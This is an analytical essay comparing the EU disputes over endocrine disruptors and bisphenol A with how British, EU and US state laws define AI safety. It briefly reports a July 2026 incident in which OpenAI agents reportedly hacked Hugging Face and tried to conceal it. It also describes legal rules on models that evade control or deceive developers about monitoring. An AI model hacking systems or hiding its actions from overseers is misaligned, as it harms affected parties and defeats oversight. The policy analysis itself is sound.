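In September 2013 the journalists Horel and Bienkowski reported, in *Scientists Critical of EU's Draft Chemical Regulation Policy Have Industry Ties*, that 17 of the 18 editors had past or current ties to the chemical, pharmaceutical, cosmetics, tobacco, pesticide or biotechnology industries through research grants, consultancies or advisory posts. The editorial had disclosed none of these ties. Bas Blaauboer's research had received $529,370 from the European chemical industry's trade association between 2008 and 2010, according to Environmental Health News' *Science and conflicts of interest*. Wolfgang Dekant had signed 18 consultancy contracts in five years. Daniel Dietrich, the lead author, had advised a research body funded by chemical, pesticide and oil companies. At least 40 of the 71 people who signed the letter to Glover also had industry ties.

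All the editors who answered the journalists denied that industry had influenced them. Blaauboer called the question "very stupid" and challenged them to find a comment of his that funding had shaped. Dekant said that nobody could do research any longer without money from all kinds of sources. Dietrich defended the lack of disclosure by saying that the text was an editorial, not data about a particular chemical, and argued that the subject distracted from "the real issue". Sonja von Aulock, the only editor without known industry ties, also said that working with industry does not make a scientist biased. SEJ's *Scientist With Extensive Industry Ties Quits EU Advisory Panel* reports that Dekant later resigned from one of the Commission's scientific committees.

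The investigators had a connection to the dispute as well. Pete Myers, the founder of Environmental Health News, which published the investigation, had signed another rebuttal of the editorial with 103 other scientists and editors, as the article disclosed. Bergman's group declared no competing interests but noted that several members had written official reports on the subject for the Commission and the United Nations. Those members had a professional stake in how people received the reports.

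The investigation established that the ties existed and that the editorial had not disclosed them. It did not show that anybody had paid for the editorial or that the ties had changed the editors' views. Elliott and Resnik cite psychological studies in which financial interests swayed people who were trying to be objective, and people underestimated the effect. They also cite surveys in which industry toxicologists judged chemicals less risky than academic toxicologists did. Such findings are a reason for disclosure, but they can't show whether a particular argument is wrong. The editors' claim about thresholds was weak because of the limits on what an experiment can detect, regardless of who had funded the editors.

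### The court ruling and the Berlin agreement

In October 2013 Glover brought members of both camps together. They quickly accepted the WHO definition and agreed that experiments could not establish thresholds, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists agree Possibly no thresholds for EDCs*. They still disagreed about whether to consider potency and exposure when identifying a disruptor or at a later stage.

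The December deadline passed without criteria because the Commission had decided to study the economic and social effects of the possible definitions instead. In 2015, according to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and Horel alleged that chemical companies had lobbied for this study to cause delay. The Commission's 2014 plan for the study listed four options: keep the interim rules, adopt the WHO definition, add lower categories for suspected disruptors, or add potency to the definition. The potency option resembled British and German proposals explicitly intended to limit how many substances the pesticide and biocide laws would ban. Slama and colleagues objected that regulators do not use potency to decide whether a substance is a carcinogen, and preferred to grade disruptors by strength of evidence.

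Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, joined the case on Sweden's side (Council of the European Union, *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, 2016). On 16 December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The duty to adopt criteria was "clear, precise and unconditional" (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015). The Commission had argued that its draft had attracted criticism in summer 2013, but the court held that this did not excuse it from the deadline. The editorial had at least given the Commission a justification for delay, whether or not it was the real reason.

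Scientists from both sides, including Dietrich and Bergman, then met at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) in Berlin on 11 and 12 April 2016, with Glover as moderator. The 23 participants reached a consensus, which Solecki, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2016) set out in *Scientific principles for the identification of endocrine-disrupting chemicals*. They agreed that the law required only hazard identification, which means determining whether a chemical is an endocrine disruptor. Assessors can do this without knowing thresholds, dose-response curves, potency or exposure, which they need for estimating how much harm the chemical does. The participants did not expect to agree about thresholds or non-monotonic curves soon, and wrote that this should not delay regulation.

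The toxicologists won the requirement that a chemical cause harm, and not merely affect hormones, to count as a disruptor. Their opponents kept potency out of the identification of disruptors, except that a chemical might not be identified if it acted only at extremely high doses. The participants could also leave their scientific dispute unresolved, because it now belonged to a later step.

In pesticide and biocide law, however, officials seldom reach the later step, because identification usually leads to refusal. Leaving potency out of the definition therefore largely left it out of the decision. Some toxicologists continued to argue that potency mattered. According to the Food Packaging Forum, seven scientists stressed potency and exposure at a meeting with the EU's health commissioner in early May 2016. Horel reported that all seven had ties to the chemical industry. In July Dietrich,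 Dekant and colleagues (2016) argued in *Allowing pseudoscience into EU risk assessment processes is eroding public trust* that regulation should rest on risk assessment, whatever the industry wanted, because that approach was scientifically sound and had protected Europeans. Two of their co-authors, Helmut Greim and Alan Boobis, had also taken part in the Berlin meeting. They could consistently accept that meeting's definition of a disruptor and reject the law that attached a ban to it.

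The Commission later set criteria for pesticides and biocides. In October 2020 it proposed extending them to all EU legislation and banning disruptors from consumer products except where they were essential to society. According to *Reasons for Reinforcing the Regulation of Chemicals in Europe* (Millstone and Clausing, 2023), the EU had banned very few disruptors by January 2023, although scientists knew of or suspected about 800. BfR staff argued in response to the 2020 plan that existing rules already kept toxicological risks to a minimum. In *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, Natsch (2021) welcomed the aim of reducing pollution but warned against scientific shortcuts. Natsch works for the fragrance company Givaudan, and Clausing works for the campaign group Pesticide Action Network.

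### Good Laboratory Practice and the bisphenol A studies

While European scientists argued over a definition, a dispute over bisphenol A was about which studies regulators should consider at all. Manufacturers make about 10 million tonnes of the chemical a year, and people take in small amounts, mainly through food.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for laboratories that test drugs and chemicals for regulators. It covers the care of animals and equipment, staff training, written protocols and the storage of raw data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced it in 1978, after investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States, was falsifying results. The fraud put 15% of the pesticides on the American market in doubt. The Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more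 than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and in 1983 three Industrial Bio-Test employees were convicted and sentenced to prison.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, objected that regulators had turned GLP, a safeguard against fraud, into a test of scientific quality. The FDA and EFSA had declared bisphenol A safe at current exposures based mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. They had given little weight to hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which reported harm at very low doses, mainly because those studies did not follow GLP. Universities rarely adopt its costly record-keeping, so requiring GLP excluded most academic research, however good, without anyone having to assess each study.

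According to Myers and colleagues, GLP ensures good records but not a sensible design or a sensitive test. Academic research has other safeguards, since experts review the proposal and the paper, and other laboratories try to repeat the result. Some GLP studies had serious faults. One used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at doses more than 100 times those in contraceptive pills, so it was unlikely to react to a weaker chemical. Two others included a positive control, a group given a substance with a known effect to check that the test works. The controls showed no effect, and an American government panel rejected both studies.

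Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the main rat and mouse studies of bisphenol A, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009). She argued that exploratory research looks for possible hazards, often with few animals, with doses or routes that do not match human exposure, and with measurements that nobody has linked to disease. Guideline studies, she wrote, follow a design that governments have agreed on, use enough animals to detect a real effect, and produce records that let anyone reconstruct the work. Tyl's rat study covered three generations, with 30 animals of each sex in each dose group and generation, and found no effects at low doses. An exploratory study that reported enlarged prostates in mice had only six or seven males in each group, and two larger studies failed to repeat the result. Tyl added that people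 swallow bisphenol A, and that the gut and liver convert more than 95% of a swallowed dose into an inactive form before it enters the general circulation.

The positive controls had failed in the two larger studies that Tyl cited. Myers's side took the failure as proof that the experiments had not worked. Tyl answered that vom Saal himself had recommended the control dose, and that nobody had ever reproduced its supposed effect on the prostate. The two sides disagreed about whether the control should have worked, and the experiments could not show which was right.

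Tyl did not want regulators to ignore academic research. She noted that nearly all the newer measurements in official guidelines had come from it, and that regulators could use an unvalidated measurement if its link to harm was clear. American authorities, for example, had used testosterone levels in rat foetuses to assess phthalates. But validating a new test takes time, and Tyl acknowledged that large guideline studies are very expensive and that manufacturers or governments usually pay for them. The rule for admitting evidence therefore favoured whoever could afford such studies, even if nobody intended it to.

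In a further reply, *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) questioned Tyl's data. Untreated male mice in Tyl's study had prostates weighing 74 milligrams on average, against 48 milligrams for similar mice in an earlier study at the same institute. This suggested that the dissectors had included other tissue. Tyl had also given the mice's age as about 14 weeks in the original paper, 18 weeks in the 2009 reply and 24 weeks in testimony to the FDA. GLP is meant to ensure that laboratory records can resolve such discrepancies, and the original records presumably could, but following GLP had not made the reported ages consistent.

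Vom Saal and Myers also pointed out that every industry-funded study had found no low-dose effects, while more than 200 government-funded studies had found some. However, one of the guideline studies that found no effect had funding from Japan's health ministry. Funding and study design were too closely linked to tell from this pattern alone which explained the results.

### How one chemical acquired such different limits

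Since 2006, official bodies have proposed five values for the amount of bisphenol A a person can safely take in every day. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) lists them, and the table below converts them to nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight.

| Year | Body | Safe daily intake (ng/kg) | Effect behind the value |
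|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice |
| 2015 | EFSA, provisional | 4,000 | Kidney effects in mice, with an extra margin for uncertainty |
| 2021 | EFSA, draft | 0.04 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA, final | 0.2 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | BfR | 200 | Lower sperm counts in rats |

The highest value is 250,000 times EFSA's final one. Including the withdrawn draft would make the range five times wider. An intake of 400 nanograms per kilogram a day, at the top of the usual European estimates for adults, is less than 1% of the 2006 limit but 2,000 times the 2023 limit. These estimates come mostly from data for 2008 to 2012, and exposure has probably fallen since.

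EFSA based its 2006 value on Tyl's studies, which found no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram a day, and divided that dose by 100. For the 2023 value it chose a study in which Luo and colleagues gave pregnant mice bisphenol A in their drinking water and counted Th17 cells, which are immune cells involved in inflammation, in the spleens of the offspring. In female offspring, these made up about 1.2% of the relevant cells without bisphenol A, 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. EFSA calculated a starting dose of 0.53 micrograms per kilogram, about 9,400 times lower than in 2006. The remaining difference between the two values, a factor of roughly 26, arose because EFSA converted the mouse dose into a much smaller human equivalent before dividing by 50. Most of the gap therefore came from the choice of study and effect.

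Leist and colleagues, writing for a food safety commission of the German Research Foundation, concluded that the mouse study could not support a safe limit. Nobody knows whether more Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen lead to disease, or whether the same change happens in people. The study's researchers did not measure how much bisphenol A reached the young mice, name the maker or ingredients of the feed, or share their raw data. The feed matters because ordinary rodent food often contains soya, which has oestrogen-like compounds of its own. Other laboratories had not repeated the result, and a large American research programme had found no inflammation at much higher doses. The European Medicines Agency also criticised EFSA's choice. Jan Hengstler, the last author of the German critique, had signed the 2013 editorial, although the critique's arguments don't depend on that.

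Each side in the bisphenol A dispute demanded independent replication of the other's preferred study. In 2008 Myers and colleagues faulted GLP studies because other laboratories did not have to confirm them. In 2024 Leist and colleagues faulted an academic study for the same reason. Most European regulators can only assess studies that others have done, and Leist and colleagues proposed letting agencies commission a decisive experiment when published results conflict.

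EFSA's change of approach also ended the priority given to guideline studies, since an academic study now set the strictest limit. In December 2024 the Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, with transition periods for industry.

### Did either side exclude the other?

*Chemical controversy*, a 2020 thesis by McIlroy-Young, compared a focus group of scientists who favoured hazard-based regulation with one of scientists who favoured risk assessment. The hazard group talked about the complexity of environmental problems and industry's influence on regulators, while the risk group talked about obstacles to efficient policymaking. Each group described the other side as biased and its own as the source of good science. McIlroy-Young interpreted this as a boundary struggle, but also concluded that each approach contributes something the other lacks. Two groups are too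 few to show how common these views are.

Of the three signs of boundary-work, the first is the easiest to find. The editors rejected the Commission's rule on animal results because a negative cannot be proved, but they did not apply that objection to their own claim about thresholds. Resources are harder to trace, because these sources do not compare research budgets before and after a decision. As for standing, the GLP rule excluded academic scientists from the evidence on bisphenol A for years, but the exclusion was partial and temporary. Academics kept publishing and advising governments, and in Berlin they negotiated with toxicologists as equals.

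### What carries over to AI and what does not

The Berlin agreement suggests that officials can define a danger before experts agree on how large it is. Experts who disagree about how likely a terrorist is to use an AI model might still agree that the model can help a beginner make a pathogen. Such agreement is harder to reach when identifying a danger has automatic consequences, which AISI's findings do not have.

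The history of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a warning for any institute that sets standards for AI tests. A rule that accepts only repeatable laboratory tests would admit evidence about pathogens more readily than evidence about an employer's hiring tool. The people who wrote such a rule could have good reasons for wanting reliable evidence, as the regulators who wrote GLP did.

The parallel is limited. Toxicologists could measure a dose in milligrams and compare results from animals across decades, whereas AI researchers have no common unit for exposure to a model. Bisphenol A was the same molecule in 2023 as in 2006, but companies replace AI models within months, so a long study may describe a system that nobody uses any more. However, AI researchers can test the actual model instead of inferring its behaviour from another species.

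The scientists in Berlin also agreed on which outcomes were bad, such as infertility and birth defects, but disagreed about which chemicals caused them and at what dose. Much of the argument over AI safety is instead about which harms an institute should work on. Separating hazard from risk cannot settle that, because an official may accept that a hiring tool discriminates and still decide that discrimination is another department's responsibility.

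## How laws and mandates define safety as frontier risk

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines AI safety broadly but leaves several of the harms in that definition to other bodies. The government published this guidance in October 2023 for the meeting that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted definitions that apply only to the most advanced models, and the two American definitions are also limited to very large disasters.

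### The British definition of 2023

The British guidance noted that AI safety had no agreed definition, and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, economic or of some other type. This definition sets no minimum scale of harm, so it covers harm to a single rejected job applicant as well as an epidemic.

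The summit had a narrower agenda, concentrating on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and on a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Delegates would mainly discuss loss of control and misuse, such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. The government accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate jobs on a large scale. It thought those risks were best dealt with through existing international work, for example at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through each country's own policies.

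The scope also affected the guest list. The summit had room for about 100 people, and the government planned to invite countries, companies, academics and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area". That wording probably favoured people who worked on misuse or loss of control over people who studied discrimination in recruitment. But the government held four events beforehand with the Royal Society and other partners to hear from a wider group.

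Other British documents from the same weeks listed different risks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed societal harms, along with misuse and loss of control, as subjects for the summit. According to TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, the government promised that the new AI Safety Institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Statement on Safety Testing* called for tests of abilities that threaten national security or public safety, or that may cause "significant societal harms". But the government's *Chair's Statement* recorded that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

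A description that changes with the audience is one sign of boundary-work, but the evidence here is weak because the documents had different purposes. One set the agenda for a two-day meeting, while another announced a permanent institute with time to study more subjects. Even so, the variation meant that people who later disagreed about the institute's scope could each quote an official text in support.

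Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, challenged the summit's emphasis in November 2023. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang interprets this as a question about whose safety the summit was about. Harris measured severity by what a harm does to its victim, whereas American legislators later measured it mainly by the number of victims.

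The British definition has lasted, although ministers narrowed AISI's remit in 2025. Rough still cited it in October 2026 as the government's interpretation of AI safety, but it places no duties on companies. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a law to do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, but that power is aimed mainly at a present harm, illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by October 2026.

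### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, these duties apply to only a small number of companies with the most advanced models. Systemic risks include those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, a range almost as wide as in the British definition. The main restriction is that the risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", the abilities that distinguish the most advanced models.

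Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, and they worked on it for nine months, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. During that time, the drafters shortened the list of risks that every company has to assess.

The third draft, published in March 2025, had a compulsory list and an optional one. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* explains that the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. Four risks remained compulsory:

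- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The optional list included child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without the subject's consent, environmental damage, and threats to democracy and the financial system.

The drafters seem to have reasoned that risks to human rights do not mainly come from high-impact capabilities. A weak language model can pick up bias from its training text as easily as a frontier model can, whereas helping a beginner make a pathogen probably requires a frontier model's special abilities. This reasoning is weaker if the number of people a model affects matters as much as what it can do. When thousands of employers build hiring tools on one popular model, its bias can affect far more applicants than any single employer's prejudice could.

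Digital rights groups objected. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's own preamble mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that international work had identified. It also called the draft an international outlier, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted privacy and environmental risks as systemic. But the Report and the Act use "systemic" differently, which weakens the comparison. In the Report, it refers to the effects of AI's spread through society, whichever model causes them, while in the Act it refers to the effects of what the most advanced models can do.

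The critics had a stronger case about the practical consequences. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil society groups warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to include. Companies could also refuse to give European firms that build products on their models information about the other risks. An auditor who specialises in discrimination would then have had work only if the company had included discrimination.

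The final Code of July 2025 kept the same four compulsory risks but added a duty to look for others. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must list possible systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights when it does so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar account. A company therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no such risk on a systemic scale. The effect of this duty depends largely on how closely the EU AI Office checks that conclusion.

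The chapter also applies to models, not to the products other firms build with them, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes clear. If a small firm sells a hiring tool built on a frontier model, only the company that made the model has duties under this chapter. Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses of AI, including recruitment.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

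California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and all developers of frontier models must report certain incidents to the state. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

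- It comes from a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on the model, or use of it, will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
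- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The Act excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

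The 10^26 threshold measures the computing that went into a model, not what the model can do, so the Act does not apply to an equally dangerous model built with less computing. The legislature knew the threshold would become outdated and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It said it left out smaller developers because it wanted to warn the public about serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that those companies' models might need legislation later.

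New York's legislature adopted an almost identical definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The conditions and exclusions in the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's. The main differences concern enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million for each violation.

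Legislators considered higher limits before settling on 50 people. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of SB 53 that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the New York State Senate published an earlier RAISE bill that covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people. An incident that killed 60 people would meet the limit in both final laws but in neither earlier version. New York's earlier bill also covered some models that developers produce by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The final version has no separate rule for them.

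Other American legislators have copied the definition. Illinois has passed SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In July 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would apply nearly the same definition nationwide and also count help with a cyber weapon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

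These laws are unusual because most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination and decisions about consumers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Some states have also considered rules for companion chatbots and mental health treatment (ZwillGen, 2025). States have therefore dealt with other harms, but seldom in laws on "safety" and "frontier" models.

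### Lower thresholds for reporting

Under both state laws, a developer may have to report an incident that falls far short of a catastrophe. If a model escapes human control and causes a single death or injury, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident". The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

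The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face shows how much these details matter. Nobody reported a death or injury, so the rule on loss of control would probably not have applied. The agents tried to conceal what they had done, but a company could dispute whether that met the conditions for deception. The FRONTIER Act would remove this uncertainty by making any loss of control reportable, even without an injury. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment.

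But the bill's strongest power, suspending a model, would still depend on the higher threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could use it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, so officials would learn about many more incidents than they could act on.

### Which experts the American laws involve

California's definition of safety as catastrophic risk also determines whom its law protects and consults. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen would qualify. A colleague who tests the same model for bias against job applicants probably would not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

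Large developers must also explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require this for discrimination. Under the FRONTIER Act, panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the government on which organisations to license as assessors. Annual auditors would need staff with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". Both provisions would create paid or influential work for specialists in frontier risk.

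The choice of public body follows a similar pattern. California directs incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois gave its law to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Both agencies are used to planning for disasters. New York chose a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will share its running costs. This gives the office a steady income for work on catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on yearly state budget decisions.

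SB 53 includes people from outside the safety community in one place, a 14-member group that would plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three seats are for public interest advocates, such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and three are for labour organisations. The cluster is meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". These members would advise on access to computing, not on catastrophic risk, and the group can start work only if the state funds it.

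A narrow definition also limits what the law overrides. SB 53 stops cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but leaves them free to regulate discrimination by AI because it falls outside the definition.

### Sixty deaths in one incident or in many

The harm must come from a single incident, so if frontier models cause 60 deaths, whether the deaths exceed the limit depends on how they are spread across incidents.

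| What happens | Total deaths | Deaths in the largest incident | More than 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in one attack | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Two such attacks kill 30 people each | 60 | 30 | No |
| Sixty people harm themselves after separate conversations with a chatbot | 60 | 1 | No |

The law's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident. Casualties are not added up across incidents, so 6,000 incidents that each killed one person would not meet it.

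The $1 billion threshold for property damage works the same way. If fraudsters use AI to take $15,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total is $1.5 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold.

Two legal questions make the result less certain than the arithmetic. The first is what counts as one "incident", which neither California nor New York defined for this purpose. A lawyer could argue that a faulty chatbot update was a single incident, even if the deaths that followed took months. That argument would get past the threshold of 50, but the deaths would still have to involve one of the listed dangerous actions. Encouraging self-harm is not help with a weapon, and it is generally a different offence from murder. The second question, which a court might have to decide, is whether a chatbot that ignored its developer's instructions had "evaded control".

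The definition also concerns risks a developer can foresee, not deaths that have already happened. Sixty separate deaths might persuade a developer that something worse could happen in one incident, but they would not by themselves make the risk catastrophic under the law.

Legislators could have chosen a different test, such as total deaths in a year. That would have captured the chatbot case, but a developer would have had to count deaths across millions of conversations and decide which ones its model had caused. A single large incident is easier to identify. Like the tests that toxicologists preferred in the dispute over endocrine disruptors, the rule favours harms that people can observe and attribute clearly.

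### What companies and the International AI Safety Report include

Both state legislatures took the idea of a "frontier AI framework" from industry. In this document, a developer explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each note that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and both require large developers to have one.

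Silva and Oduro (2026) conclude in *Whose Safety?* that most company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The list of dangerous actions in the state laws covers the same subjects and adds a few crimes. Companies' views of serious risk may therefore have shaped the legal definition, but legislators and companies could instead have followed the same researchers. SB 53 also drew on a report by a group of experts that California's governor had commissioned.

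Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination. A company might have to add safeguards once its model can help with a weapon, for example, but not if the model treats Black applicants worse than white ones. They take a side in the dispute, arguing that AI safety is impossible while the field ignores racism against Black people, but they report two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

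These exceptions show that a developer can list discrimination as a risk in its safety framework and attach a procedure to it. They don't show that NVIDIA's or Cohere's models discriminate less than their competitors' models, since a framework describes what a company plans to do. Business may partly explain why these companies included discrimination. Cohere sells mainly to other companies, and an employer who buys a model has reason to worry about claims from rejected applicants.

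The EU's list has also become a standard for judging companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU Code, including its four compulsory risks (weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control). METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework for developers, treats those four as the primary categories and adds a process for identifying others. It defines systemic risk as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. A company that followed the sample would cover more subjects than SB 53 requires, but its most detailed commitments would still concern the four compulsory risks.

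The International AI Safety Report is much broader than the laws. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its 2025 edition treats both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, because in each case a model does something its developer did not intend. This groups a concern of the AI ethics community with a central concern of the AI safety community, whereas the laws separate them. The scientists who write the Report can be broad because companies have less reason to oppose including a harm in a research review than in a legal definition, which creates duties and penalties.

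### Four cases under each definition

The table below applies these definitions to four harms. "Possibly" and "probably" mark interpretations that a company or regulator could dispute.

| Harm | UK definition, 2023 | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | International AI Safety Report | Most company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Included, and a focus of the summit | Every company must assess it | Included if one incident could pass the limits on deaths, injuries or damage | Malicious use | Included |
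| Large-scale hiring discrimination | Included, but left to other bodies | Only if the company judges it systemic | Not included | Malfunction | Not included, except at NVIDIA and Cohere |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Included | Possibly, as a risk to public health | Probably not, if the deaths are separate | Probably a malfunction | Outside the usual subjects |
| AI-enabled fraud | Included | Possibly, if the company judges it systemic | Only if a model acts without human oversight and takes more than $1 billion in one incident | Malicious use | Outside the usual subjects, unless it involves hacking |

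Help with a biological weapon is the only harm that every definition clearly includes. It involves an advanced model and could kill many people at once, and testers can look for it before release.

Fraud shows that whether official definitions cover a harm depends on more than its severity. AISI covers fraud as a security matter, while California's SB 53 covers theft "by false pretense" only where no human meaningfully supervises the model. A criminal who reads and sends scam messages written by a chatbot is supervising it, so even a very large fraud of that kind would not be a catastrophic risk under the law.

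Hiring discrimination meets almost none of the conditions in the American laws. It usually causes no death, serious injury or property damage, and it involves none of the listed actions. SB 53 adds to a developer's other legal duties without replacing them, so a rejected applicant in California can still sue an employer under discrimination law. But the applicant must first suspect that the software was biased, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to test it for bias before the employer starts using it.

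## From safety to security: how the UK and US institutes were redefined

The British and American governments redefined their AI institutes in 2025 by announcement, because no law had set out what either institute was for, whereas California and New York needed legislation to define catastrophic risk. The UK dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February (AISI) and the US did the same in June (CAISI), and both tied their institute's tests more closely to national security. British ministers insisted that little had changed, but the US Commerce Secretary presented the new name as a break with the past.

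### What British ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. The UK government published a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February, Kyle issued a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), and sent Chi Onwurah's science committee a letter that gave more of the reasoning (Kyle, 2025).

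All three texts list the same risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They differ on how much was changing.

| | Press release | Written statement | Letter to Onwurah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the work changing? | It "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The name reflects what the team has "always focussed on" | The change matches "public expectations" of such a body |
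| Bias | AISI "will not focus on" it | The work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias | AISI "will not focus on" it |
| Who handles bias instead? | Not mentioned | Two programmes in Kyle's department | The same two programmes |
| Danger from models themselves, apart from misuse | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Someone who read only the press release would probably have thought AISI was giving up work on bias, while the written statement gives the impression that AISI had hardly done any. The statement also refers to a different job, "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which sounds like the work of a court or a censor. The 2023 plan had asked AISI to test for biased outputs. A tester might, for example, give a model the same job application under several names and compare the scores. The tester has to choose a measure, but that doesn't decide for anyone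 else what discrimination means.

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, went further in the press release, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". This is wrong about what the government had promised, because the 2023 plan also covered effects on society, but it is nearly right about what AISI had done, since none of its first published tests covered those effects.

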